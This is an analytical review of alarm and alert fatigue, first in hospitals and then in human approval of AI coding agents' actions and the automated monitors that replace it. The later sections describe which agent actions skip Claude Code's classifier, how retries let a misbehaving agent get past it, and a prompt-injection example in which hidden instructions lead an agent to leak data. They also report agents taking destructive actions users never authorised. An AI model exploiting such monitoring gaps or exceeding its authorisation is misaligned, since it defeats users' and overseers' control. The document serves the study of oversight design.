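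*Evaluation of two SpO2 alarm strategies during automated FiO2 control* tested looser alarm settings on newborns in intensive care. Each baby spent time under both the tight and the loose settings, in random order. The loose settings greatly reduced the number and duration of oxygen alarms without compromising safety. However, a machine was automatically adjusting the babies' oxygen, so it could correct many dips in oxygen levels before a nurse needed to act. Looser settings may be less safe where a nurse has to make every correction.

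Taenzer and colleagues (2010), whose study Paine and colleagues review, described a hospital ward that began to monitor every patient's oxygen continuously, using wide alarm limits and delays. The monitors produced only four alarms per patient per day. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care fell from 5.6 to 2.9 per 1,000 patient-days. The researchers followed other wards over the same period, which makes a hospital-wide trend a less likely explanation. The study suggests that a hospital can monitor many more patients without overwhelming its staff with alarms. It does not show that cutting existing alarms saves patients, because much of the benefit may have come from the extra monitoring.

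### Better signals, training and packages of changes

Some projects tried to prevent false alarms by improving the signal from the patient. In a 2013 study by Cvach and colleagues, alarms fell 46% when the electrodes on patients' chests were changed every day, but the study had no comparison group and no statistical test. Mammone's *Effects of Nursing Interventions on Physiologic Monitor Alarm Rates* found no benefit from a daily routine of skin preparation and high-quality electrodes, although a lower oxygen limit with a longer delay did reduce non-actionable alarms. Albert and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned hospital units to disposable or reusable wires. Disposable wires produced 29% fewer alarms about lost signals but about the same number of alarms caused by interference.

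The effect of training is harder to judge. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, observers counted 694 alarms before nurses attended workshops and 522 afterwards, and the share that were false fell from 79.5% to 48.9%. By those percentages, false alarms fell from about 552 to 255, while true alarms rose from about 141 to 262. Training nurses should not nearly double the number of real problems, so the patients may have been sicker in the second period, or the observers may have classified alarms differently. Training may therefore explain only part of the improvement.

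Dandoy and colleagues (2014) made several changes together in a 24-bed transplant unit at Cincinnati Children's Hospital: they widened limits, added delays, replaced electrodes daily and stopped monitoring children who no longer needed it. Alarms fell from 180 to 40 per patient per day, and Paine and colleagues report that staff missed no sudden deterioration. Relias Media's *'Alarm Fatigue' Cured by Reducing Unnecessary Cardiac Monitor Warnings* (2016) reports that compliance with the new process rose from 38% to 95% when alarms fell. That process included steps such as changing electrodes, which probably helped to cause the fall, so the rise in compliance does not show that nurses responded to more alarms.

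### Tiers

IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for medical alarms, sorts alarms into high, medium and low priority. The priority depends on how serious the harm could be if nobody responds, and how soon it could happen:

| Possible harm | Too soon for staff to correct the problem | Usually enough time to correct it | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
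| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low, or no signal |

This ranking does not take into account how likely an alarm is to be true. A monitor that wrongly detects a stopped heart still gives a high-priority alarm, so a hospital can follow the standard exactly and have a top tier full of false alarms. Staff learn from experience how seriously to take each tier, so they may come to take the top one less seriously.

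*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared how clinicians responded to drug warnings at two teaching hospitals. Both hospitals' software used the same service to detect dangerous combinations of drugs, but only one hospital displayed the warnings differently according to severity. The hospitals' records covered 71,350 warnings.

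| Warning | Accepted with tiers | Accepted without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

*Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a presentation slide with results from the two sites, labels the 100% figure a "hard stop", which means that the software refused the order and clinicians could not override the warning. The figure therefore shows that blocking works as intended, but not that clinicians read the warnings more carefully.

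The difference for moderately severe warnings is more informative because clinicians could still override them. The slide suggests that the tiered hospital did better because fewer software interruptions left clinicians less tired of warnings. That is plausible, but the two hospitals had different clinicians and patients, and Paterno and colleagues did not assign the designs at random.

Another hospital simply stopped showing a whole tier. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compared five months before and after Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center limited its interaction warnings to severe ones. Orders that set off at least one medication warning fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. The researchers then looked at orders with only one warning, so that they could tell what the clinician was responding to:

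| Type of warning | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Drug allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |

The acceptance rate for interaction warnings nearly doubled to 3.9%, but clinicians may not have changed their behaviour. If they had always accepted 3.9% of severe warnings and a smaller share of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate warnings would have raised the overall rate to 3.9%. The researchers could not rule this out because their earlier records did not separate the two levels. If fewer interruptions had made clinicians more attentive in general, they should also have paid more attention to duplicate and allergy warnings, but they did not. They also accepted 223 fewer interaction warnings in total, some of which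 may have been useful.

To avoid this problem, a study has to follow the same kind of warning before and after the change, because removing the least useful warnings usually improves the average for the rest.

### Routing and timed backup

When an alarm sounds in a corridor, everyone may hear it without anyone being responsible for answering it. Hospitals can instead send it to a specific nurse's phone or pager, then to someone else if the nurse does not reply in time.

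*Telemetry monitor watchers reduce bedside nurses' exposure to alarms* describes such a system in a 545-bed hospital. Two trained medical assistants sat at a central station that could display heart signals from up to 96 patients outside intensive care. They had 15 seconds to dismiss an alarm for a suspected lethal rhythm, 30 for an extremely fast or slow heart rate, and 60 for a loose wire or low battery. If they did nothing, the system texted the patient's nurse. If the nurse did not acknowledge the message within the same time limit, it went to the nurse in charge of the unit, and then to the nurse in charge of the monitoring station.

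With this design, an alarm still reaches a nurse if the watcher is too busy to look at it, but each step takes time. If nobody answers, an alarm for a suspected lethal event reaches the patient's nurse after 15 seconds, the unit's senior nurse after 30 and the station's senior nurse after 45.

Over two months, the watchers intercepted 18,051 of 20,775 alarms (87%), including 5,170 suspected lethal ones. The resuscitation team answered seven calls in that time. Five were for patients who were not on heart monitors, and the other two were for low oxygen. None followed an alarm for a suspected lethal rhythm, which suggests that the watchers missed no cardiac arrest. They could still have wrongly dismissed important episodes that did not lead to resuscitation. The researchers had no comparison group and did not measure whether nurses answered the remaining alarms faster.

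In earlier studies from the 1990s, monitor watchers helped staff detect abnormal rhythms more accurately but did not change most patient outcomes. A committee at Johns Hopkins Hospital recommended watchers for the whole hospital, but the AAMI Foundation reports that they cost too much and that the hospital lacked evidence that they worked better than cheaper methods. The two watchers at the 545-bed hospital cost about $800 a day.

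Johns Hopkins used the risk of an unheard alarm to decide which alarms needed a backup. A heart-lung support machine had a very high priority and a ventilator had a high one, so severity alone would have put them in the same group. But the heart-lung machine had a very low risk of an unheard alarm, because a caregiver was always in the room. The ventilator's risk was high, so the hospital wanted a second way to notify staff.

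A pager system that waits before sending a page may reduce alarms as well as redirect them. Cvach and colleagues tested this in 2014 and estimated a downward trend of 0.75 alarms per bed per day, but they reported no statistical test or safety outcome. The Cleveland Clinic moved its monitoring to an off-site centre and standardised the reasons for putting a patient on a heart monitor. 2 Minute Medicine, which summarises medical research, reports that weekly use of heart monitors fell by 15% over 13 months. Some of the reduction in work therefore came from monitoring fewer patients.

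### Limits for individual patients

Default limits suit an average patient, and a few patients often cause most of the alarms. *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* describes a trial at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where Bonafide and colleagues tested whether staff could address those patients' alarms in "safety huddles", short daily meetings that the units already held. The researchers paired each of eight units with a similar one and tossed a coin to decide which unit in each pair would discuss alarms.

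Every weekday except holidays, the nurse leading the huddle received a sheet listing up to four patients with the most high-priority alarms in the previous four hours. Staff agreed on changes in 62% of 580 discussions and carried out nearly all of them. The most common changes were stopping monitoring altogether (32%) and monitoring only when the child was asleep or unsupervised (24%). They widened heart rate limits in 13% of cases and set longer delays on oxygen alarms in 5%.

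The children whom staff discussed had 135 fewer alarms per day in the 24 hours after the huddle. Other children with many alarms, whom staff had not discussed, had 38 fewer. Patients picked because they had unusually many alarms will often have fewer the next day without any intervention, and in a before-and-after study with no comparison group, that drop would have looked like an effect of the huddle. The difference between the groups was 97 alarms per day, but staff did not choose at random whom to discuss, so other differences between the children may explain part of it.

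The randomised comparison between whole units found almost no effect, with two fewer alarms per patient per day (plausible range seven fewer to six more). The units that held the discussions had about 17 patients each on a typical day and discussed an average of less than one patient (0.85). If each discussion prevented 97 alarms, the average would fall by about five per patient. That is within the plausible range, so the trial could have missed a real but small benefit. Adjusting limits one patient at a time may work well for those patients but leave most of a unit's alarms in place.

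The researchers also looked for harm, and found that none of the 26 calls to the rapid response team for the children discussed resulted from a change in monitoring. That is reassuring, but with 580 discussions, a harm that follows one discussion in 200 could still have been missed by chance.

### Prompt confirmation of sepsis warnings

Two 2022 studies of TREWS, a machine-learning system that warns of sepsis, come closer to testing whether a quick response helps patients. Clinicians who receive a warning open a page in the patient's record and either confirm that they suspect sepsis or dismiss the warning. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*, by Adams, Henry and colleagues, followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals. It focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis who had a warning before they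 received antibiotics. After adjustment for severity of illness, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose clinician confirmed the warning within three hours.

In a companion study, Henry, Adams and colleagues found that clinicians evaluated 89% of warnings and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. Patients whose warnings were confirmed within three hours had their first antibiotic order about 1.85 hours sooner than other patients with sepsis.

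Those other patients had warnings too, so the studies compare prompt confirmation with late confirmation, dismissal or no answer, and cannot show how patients would have fared without TREWS. Clinicians probably confirm fastest when the signs of sepsis are obvious. A patient with unusual symptoms may get both a slower confirmation and a worse outcome because the illness is hard to recognise. A doctor who already suspects sepsis will tend to confirm the warning and order antibiotics, even if the warning added nothing to that decision. A busy ward could delay both the confirmation and the rest of the patient's care.

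The researchers adjusted for differences in the patients' records, but records do not include everything a doctor sees at the bedside. To measure the effect of the warnings, hospitals would have to randomly assign wards to receive them or not. They could also test faster responses by randomly assigning some wards a timed backup and comparing deaths as well as response times.

### The Joint Commission requirement

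American hospitals have to manage alarms even though the evidence is incomplete. The Joint Commission, which accredits many of them, introduced an alarm goal in two phases. *Nurse Competence on Physiologic Monitors Use* explains that hospitals had to identify their high-priority alarms from January 2014, and to adopt policies and train clinicians from January 2016.

The goal belonged to a chapter called the National Patient Safety Goals. In 2025, the Joint Commission announced that a new chapter, the National Performance Goals, would replace it. The change took effect on 1 January 2026 and introduced no new requirements, according to OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025).

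The alarm requirement is still in force as NPG.01.05.01 in the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025). A hospital must identify its most important alarms, considering staff opinion, the risk if nobody responds, past incidents, published guidance and whether an alarm adds needlessly to fatigue. It must also have written policies on suitable settings, who may change a limit or switch an alarm off, and how staff monitor and respond to alarms. Staff must check that individual alarms have the right settings, work properly and can be noticed.

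The requirement sets no maximum number of alarms and no response time. Alarm limits and patients vary so much between units that a national number would have little evidence behind it. But a hospital could meet the requirement without showing that its nurses respond any better.

### How strong the evidence is

Paine and colleagues found eight studies of changes to hospital monitors published by April 2015. Three had a comparison group observed over the same period, and five measured patient safety:

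| Study | Comparison group | Finding on patient safety |
|---|---|---|
| Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman | Yes, randomised | More long episodes of low oxygen with the 85% limit |
| Albert and colleagues | Yes, randomised | No adverse outcomes |
| Taenzer and colleagues | Yes, not randomised | Fewer rescues and transfers to intensive care |
| Whalen and colleagues | No | No increase in adverse events |
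| Dandoy and colleagues | No | No missed sudden deterioration |
| Graham and Cvach | No | None reported |
| Cvach and colleagues (2013) | No | None reported |
| Cvach and colleagues (2014) | No | None reported |

Alarm counts fell in nearly every project that could compare them, often by 40% or more. Paine and colleagues list eight results, none of which is a faster response to true alarms. Only Taenzer and colleagues reported better patient outcomes, on a ward that had also added monitoring. The later trials in Philadelphia and in newborn intensive care add two randomised comparisons and some reassurance about safety, but they also focused mainly on the number of alarms.

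Fewer alarms may not relieve the staff. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, concluded that new defaults and a standard training session were not enough to improve alarm fatigue in an intensive care unit. Similarly, in the project described earlier, alarms fell by about 70% but response times had not improved four months later.

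Reports of "no harm" from uncontrolled projects also deserve caution. Researchers in the recovery-room trial detected a small difference only because they recorded every patient's oxygen and had a comparison group. Staff on an ordinary ward would have trouble noticing a difference that small.

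## Experiments and usage data on people who approve agents' actions

Most hospital trials counted alarms without testing whether staff caught more of the real emergencies. Researchers can test this directly with approval prompts by planting a dangerous request and seeing whether the person refuses it. Anthropic ran the largest such experiment and used the result to justify replacing most of its prompts with a classifier.

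### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the experiment. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with its classifier's answers on the same commands.

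Anthropic reports that the testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

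Having people check the commands that the classifier allowed would have raised the number caught in this study from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Sorkin and Woods assumed this kind of overlap in mistakes in their model.

With so many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. The study's design creates more uncertainty. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have approved commands they would have refused in their own projects. Knowing about the evaluation could instead have made them more careful. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its article and developers in its chart, but neither source indicates how many could have explained what the dangerous command did, and those who couldn't would have had little basis for refusing it.

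Anthropic was also testing its own product. The classifier's rules probably describe the kind of commands that anyone would call clearly dangerous, so 89% may overstate its performance, though the gap is so wide that this is unlikely to reverse the result. More seriously, Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands. Without that rate, nobody can calculate how well they told dangerous commands from harmless ones, so the testers' low figure could mean that they failed to recognise danger or that they approved nearly everything without reading it.

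### Why testers caught less later in a session

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

This looks like a vigilance decrement, but it could equally be a prevalence effect. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester has spent longer on the task, has learned that dangerous commands are rare, and has answered dozens of requests that needed no refusal. All three increase together during a session, so the study cannot separate their effects. Anthropic could do so by giving some testers a break before the dangerous command, which should help if they are tired, and showing others several dangerous commands early on, which should help if they have come to expect none.

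The decline may also partly reflect differences between testers. Each tester encountered only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between testers who encountered it early and others who encountered it late. Anthropic does not say that it randomized the command's position or the session's length. If testers who clicked quickly got through more prompts, careless testers would be more common in the late group even if nobody's attention had declined.

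The testers' poor performance at the start is more striking than their later decline. They missed about 83% of dangerous commands early on, while Mackworth's participants missed about 16% of their targets in the first half hour. Even at the start of a session, the testers did worse than the exhausted reviewer in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, who catches 20%. Limiting the number of prompts might prevent the decline, but at best people would still miss five dangerous commands in six.

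### Approval rates and ways around the prompts

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic earlier put the figure at 93%. The company interprets the high rate as a sign that many users click by reflex, but the rate alone is not proof, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 were dangerous. Override rates for drug warnings have the same limitation.

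Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Shell commands are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which has much the same effect. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule, so between a quarter and a half of users may have turned off prompts for the commands that could do the most damage. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

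Experience seems to make automatic approval more common. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a separate Anthropic analysis found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions. Some experienced users may have learned that the agent makes few mistakes on their kind of work, while others may have tired of answering approval requests. The more experienced group also excludes people who disliked the tool and stopped using it before their 750th session.

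*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had set the agent to run without asking. A company may therefore nominally have an approval step that its users have turned off. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often automatic approval leads to damage.

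### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the classifier in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and assessed how explicitly the user had asked for it. A score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from the live database that a service depends on.

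Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions using the classifier. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level. These data are valuable because the users were doing their own work, but the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what else the safety systems flagged.

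Suppose there are 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 classifier sessions, and ten of each contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag 160 of the manual sessions and 420 of the classifier sessions, including all the harmful ones, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged classifier sessions contain serious harm, even though the two methods are equally safe. Classifier sessions run for longer without interruption, so they might well contain more minor oddities that trigger a flag. They would also have more time for something to go badly wrong, which would count against the classifier.

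Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems, so the manual sessions of people who follow that advice will include more serious accidents because the work is riskier. If the grading model has the same blind spots as the classifier, it will also miss some of the harm that the classifier let through. Anthropic could settle much of this by assigning the default mode at random and counting harm across all sessions, using a sample of the unflagged ones.

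Even if the classifier is safer for the average user, Anthropic says it is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully check every action.

### Where programmers stop checking

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied people who had time to check an agent's work and mostly tried to. Their 36 participants each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and had a silent defect that passed those checks in the other two. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functions. Smart glasses recorded where they looked, a watch recorded their heart rate and breathing, and the software logged what they did.

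Participants readily dealt with the visible failures. They found and fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Step | Tasks that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
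| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without completing all these steps. They most often failed at an early step. In 23 tasks, the programmer did only general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. One task was to add up members' charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the example would not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five other tasks, a result that revealed the defect was on the screen, but the programmer did not see what it meant.

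In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers how sure they are would therefore be a poor way to find bad reviews.

The sensors were not much better. Some eye movements differed between successful and unsuccessful tasks across the whole group, but the differences mostly disappeared or reversed when Dissanayake and colleagues compared tasks by the same person. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish success from failure. Participants did spend longer on tasks where they caught the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 on tasks where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the defect, so making a reviewer spend ten minutes on a case would not necessarily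 lead them to catch it.

Rarity cannot explain these misses, because four of the six tasks contained a defect of some kind. Skill explains some of them. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers resolved 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect, so another set of tasks could have produced a very different average.

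A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved six people, and overall, participants did no better after a visible failure than before it. If a larger study confirms the pattern, companies that plant test cases to keep reviewers alert would have to do so often.

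### Better prompts and fewer prompts

Some users approve dangerous actions because the prompt shows them too little information. In 31 of the 290 reports of damaged files, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether more information helps. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

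The researchers gave 80 unpaid volunteers one of four types of prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
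| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People given more information were better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones, although they also refused slightly more legitimate requests. With everyone's answers pooled, d′, which measures this ability separately from a general tendency to refuse, rose from about 1.3 with the short description to about 1.8 when the prompt spelled out the combined effect. Most of the improvement came from the added facts. Rearranging those facts may have helped further, but the estimated benefit over the full log was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

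Even with the short description, volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The volunteers' only job was to review requests, half of which were unsafe, while Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command as they were coding. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that oversight fails partly because the same person does the work and oversees the agent. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much this double role matters.

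The better prompts took about twice as long to answer. Someone who receives 100 prompts a day would spend 27 minutes on them at 16 seconds each, and 55 minutes at 33 seconds each. To make time for the better prompts, a company would have to send fewer of them, and it might expect people to review the remaining ones more carefully.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the participants to decide. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

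| Group | Average prompts per person | Share of prompts that went beyond the request | Share of those that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 39% | 40.3% |
| AI model screened actions | 10.0 | 70% | 46.1% |
| Wrote own rules | 10.9 | 52% | 66.8% |

Screening nearly doubled the positive predictive value of the prompts, but people approved at least as many of the actions they should have questioned as they did without screening. This suggests that people given eight fewer prompts will not automatically put the saved effort into the others. It does not disprove the case for cutting false alerts. Participants who answered all 18 prompts took less than two and a half minutes in total, so they had little time to tire, and a set of prompts in which 39% deserve refusal is very different from one in which 0.2% do.

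The group that wrote its own rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Its high approval rate is partly due to selection, because people who chose "never" for private data no longer saw the prompts they would have refused. Yan also kept recruiting for this group after random assignment had ended. But selection cannot explain all of the difference. Under their own rules, 31 people were asked whether to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, and 19 approved it. Even if the other four members of the group had all refused, the approval rate would be 54%, compared with 32% in the group asked to approve every action.

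### Requests that people examine

On this evidence, approving an agent's actions one by one is weak oversight, but people do not treat all requests alike. Among Yan's participants who answered every prompt, 88% let the agent make an unrequested phone call to the airport, 35% let it read private messages, and 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. They seem to have paid attention to each action's consequences, which the prompts described in plain language.

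An earlier experiment found a similar pattern. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied 22 people on websites designed to manipulate visitors, for instance with boxes already ticked. Each person did eight tasks alone and, for eight others, watched recordings of an agent operating a web browser. People avoided ten of the 16 kinds of manipulation more often when supervising than when working alone. The researchers count 14, but that includes four that everyone avoided both ways. The share who avoided harmful default settings rose from 33% to 80%, although this may be partly due to the agent, which had been the most cautious of six in an earlier test.

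Participants supervising the agent also focused on what it was doing and overlooked the rest of the page. They reported noticing slightly fewer manipulations than when they worked alone. But Tang and colleagues found that participants almost always examined what the agent had done when it stopped to ask for confirmation, for example before placing an order. These requests were infrequent and concerned something the participants cared about. Refusing also had no consequences for them, because they were only watching a video.

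The largest contrast is within Claude Code, where users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that the agent submits before it starts work. Programmers often reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring another approach. But they generally have to read a plan to disagree with it, so the 39% figure suggests that they engage with plans. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that planning with the agent was one of the main ways the developers kept control of it.

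A company could therefore ask for approval of plans and of a few consequential steps, and leave routine commands to a classifier. None of these studies tested that arrangement by planting the same danger in a plan and in a command. An agent also may not do what its plan describes, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers already treat the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do. A programmer could approve a plan to "clean up old branches" and still lose the remote copies, because the plan did not specify which branches the agent would delete.

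## What companies report about the agent monitors they run

An agent monitor checks some of what agents do and flags part of it. Further checks discard most of the flags, and a person reads some of the rest. A dangerous action can be missed at any of these stages, so few attacks may reach a person even if the monitor flags nearly all of them. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures for some stages of their own monitoring. GovAI knew of no other company that had published information about its offline monitoring.

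### What Claude Code's classifier checks

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier replaces most approval prompts. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

The classifier checks only some of the agent's actions. Reading, searching and edits inside the project skip it, as do actions allowed by narrow rules that users have written, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic suspends broader rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the commands that can do the most damage skip the classifier too. Edits inside the project still skipped it in October 2026, when *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compared several systems for approving agents' commands.

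For everything else, the classifier applies more than 20 default rules against actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, trust unknown code or services, or bypass review of shared systems. It also checks whether the user authorised the action. Its instructions treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised, and they don't count a question such as "can we fix this?" as permission to fix it.

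Anthropic tried showing the classifier different parts of the session. Adding the agent's explanations and the results of earlier commands made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far. With only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic chose to show it the user's messages and the commands. Changing a monitor's input can therefore shift the balance between misses and false positives, much as changing its threshold does.

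The classifier's quick first check leans towards blocking, and a slower second check reasons about whatever the first one flags. Anthropic measured both on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Measure | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
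| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes about 95% of the false positives, but it also makes the classifier miss roughly three times as many dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to a forced overwrite of the branch. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

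With only 52 cases, sampling error alone means the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. It leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, and a classifier may well miss a larger share of those.

The share of blocks that are justified depends on both these rates and how often real actions are dangerous. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the classifier would block about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones in every 10,000, so about one block in six would be justified. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, about one block in 50 would be justified.

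### Why a blocked action goes back to the agent

Anthropic sends a blocked action back to the agent instead of the user so that false positives do not keep interrupting long tasks. In a session where the classifier checks 500 harmless actions, a false positive rate of 0.4% produces two wrong blocks on average. If each one stopped the work until the user answered, an agent running overnight might get very little done. When the agent can retry, a wrong block usually requires one extra attempt and no action from the user.

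Claude Code calls the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. One block is weak evidence of trouble if most blocks are false. Three in a row are much stronger evidence, because if wrong blocks occurred independently, three harmless actions in a row would all be blocked only about once in 16 million times. In practice they are not independent, since an agent that keeps attempting the same thing will keep running into the same rule. But in that case a person does have a problem to sort out, because either the agent is trying to do something the user would not want or the classifier has misunderstood the job. The limit of 20 covers agents whose blocked attempts are spread among permitted ones. If no user is present, Claude Code ends the run at either limit.

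Retries also give a misbehaving agent more chances to get past the classifier. Suppose an agent makes three dangerous attempts and the classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing each one. At least one attempt gets through 43% of the time, and the user is never alerted. The real figure is probably lower because most agents respond to a block by trying something safer, but Anthropic's error rates do not show how often a retry achieves what the classifier blocked.

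After the call, Anthropic returns the session to manual approval, which caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands in its own experiment. Users may pay more attention to a request that follows a series of blocks, as users did to rare confirmation requests in the study by Tang and colleagues, but Anthropic's experiment did not test this.

At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, the classifier blocks at least one action in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and does not slow down legitimate work. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, false positives alone would produce the same 10% if the classifier checked about 26 harmless actions per session.

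### Tests on harder cases

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories and gave Anthropic a set of those that succeeded. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

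Because the attacks were unseen, this is good evidence that the changes work beyond the examples Anthropic studied. However, the 7% does not replace the earlier 17%, because Apollo designed its attacks to find weak points. Anthropic warns against treating the result as the miss rate on real traffic. Its article also gives no false positive rate for the new version, so some of the improvement could have come from blocking more of everything.

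An independent test produced much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how auto mode handles ambiguous requests. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to an agent that maintains software systems. The user's aim is always clear, but the request leaves open what the agent may touch, how far the damage could spread or how risky the work is. The researchers judged each of the 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked, with a plausible range of 74% to 87%.

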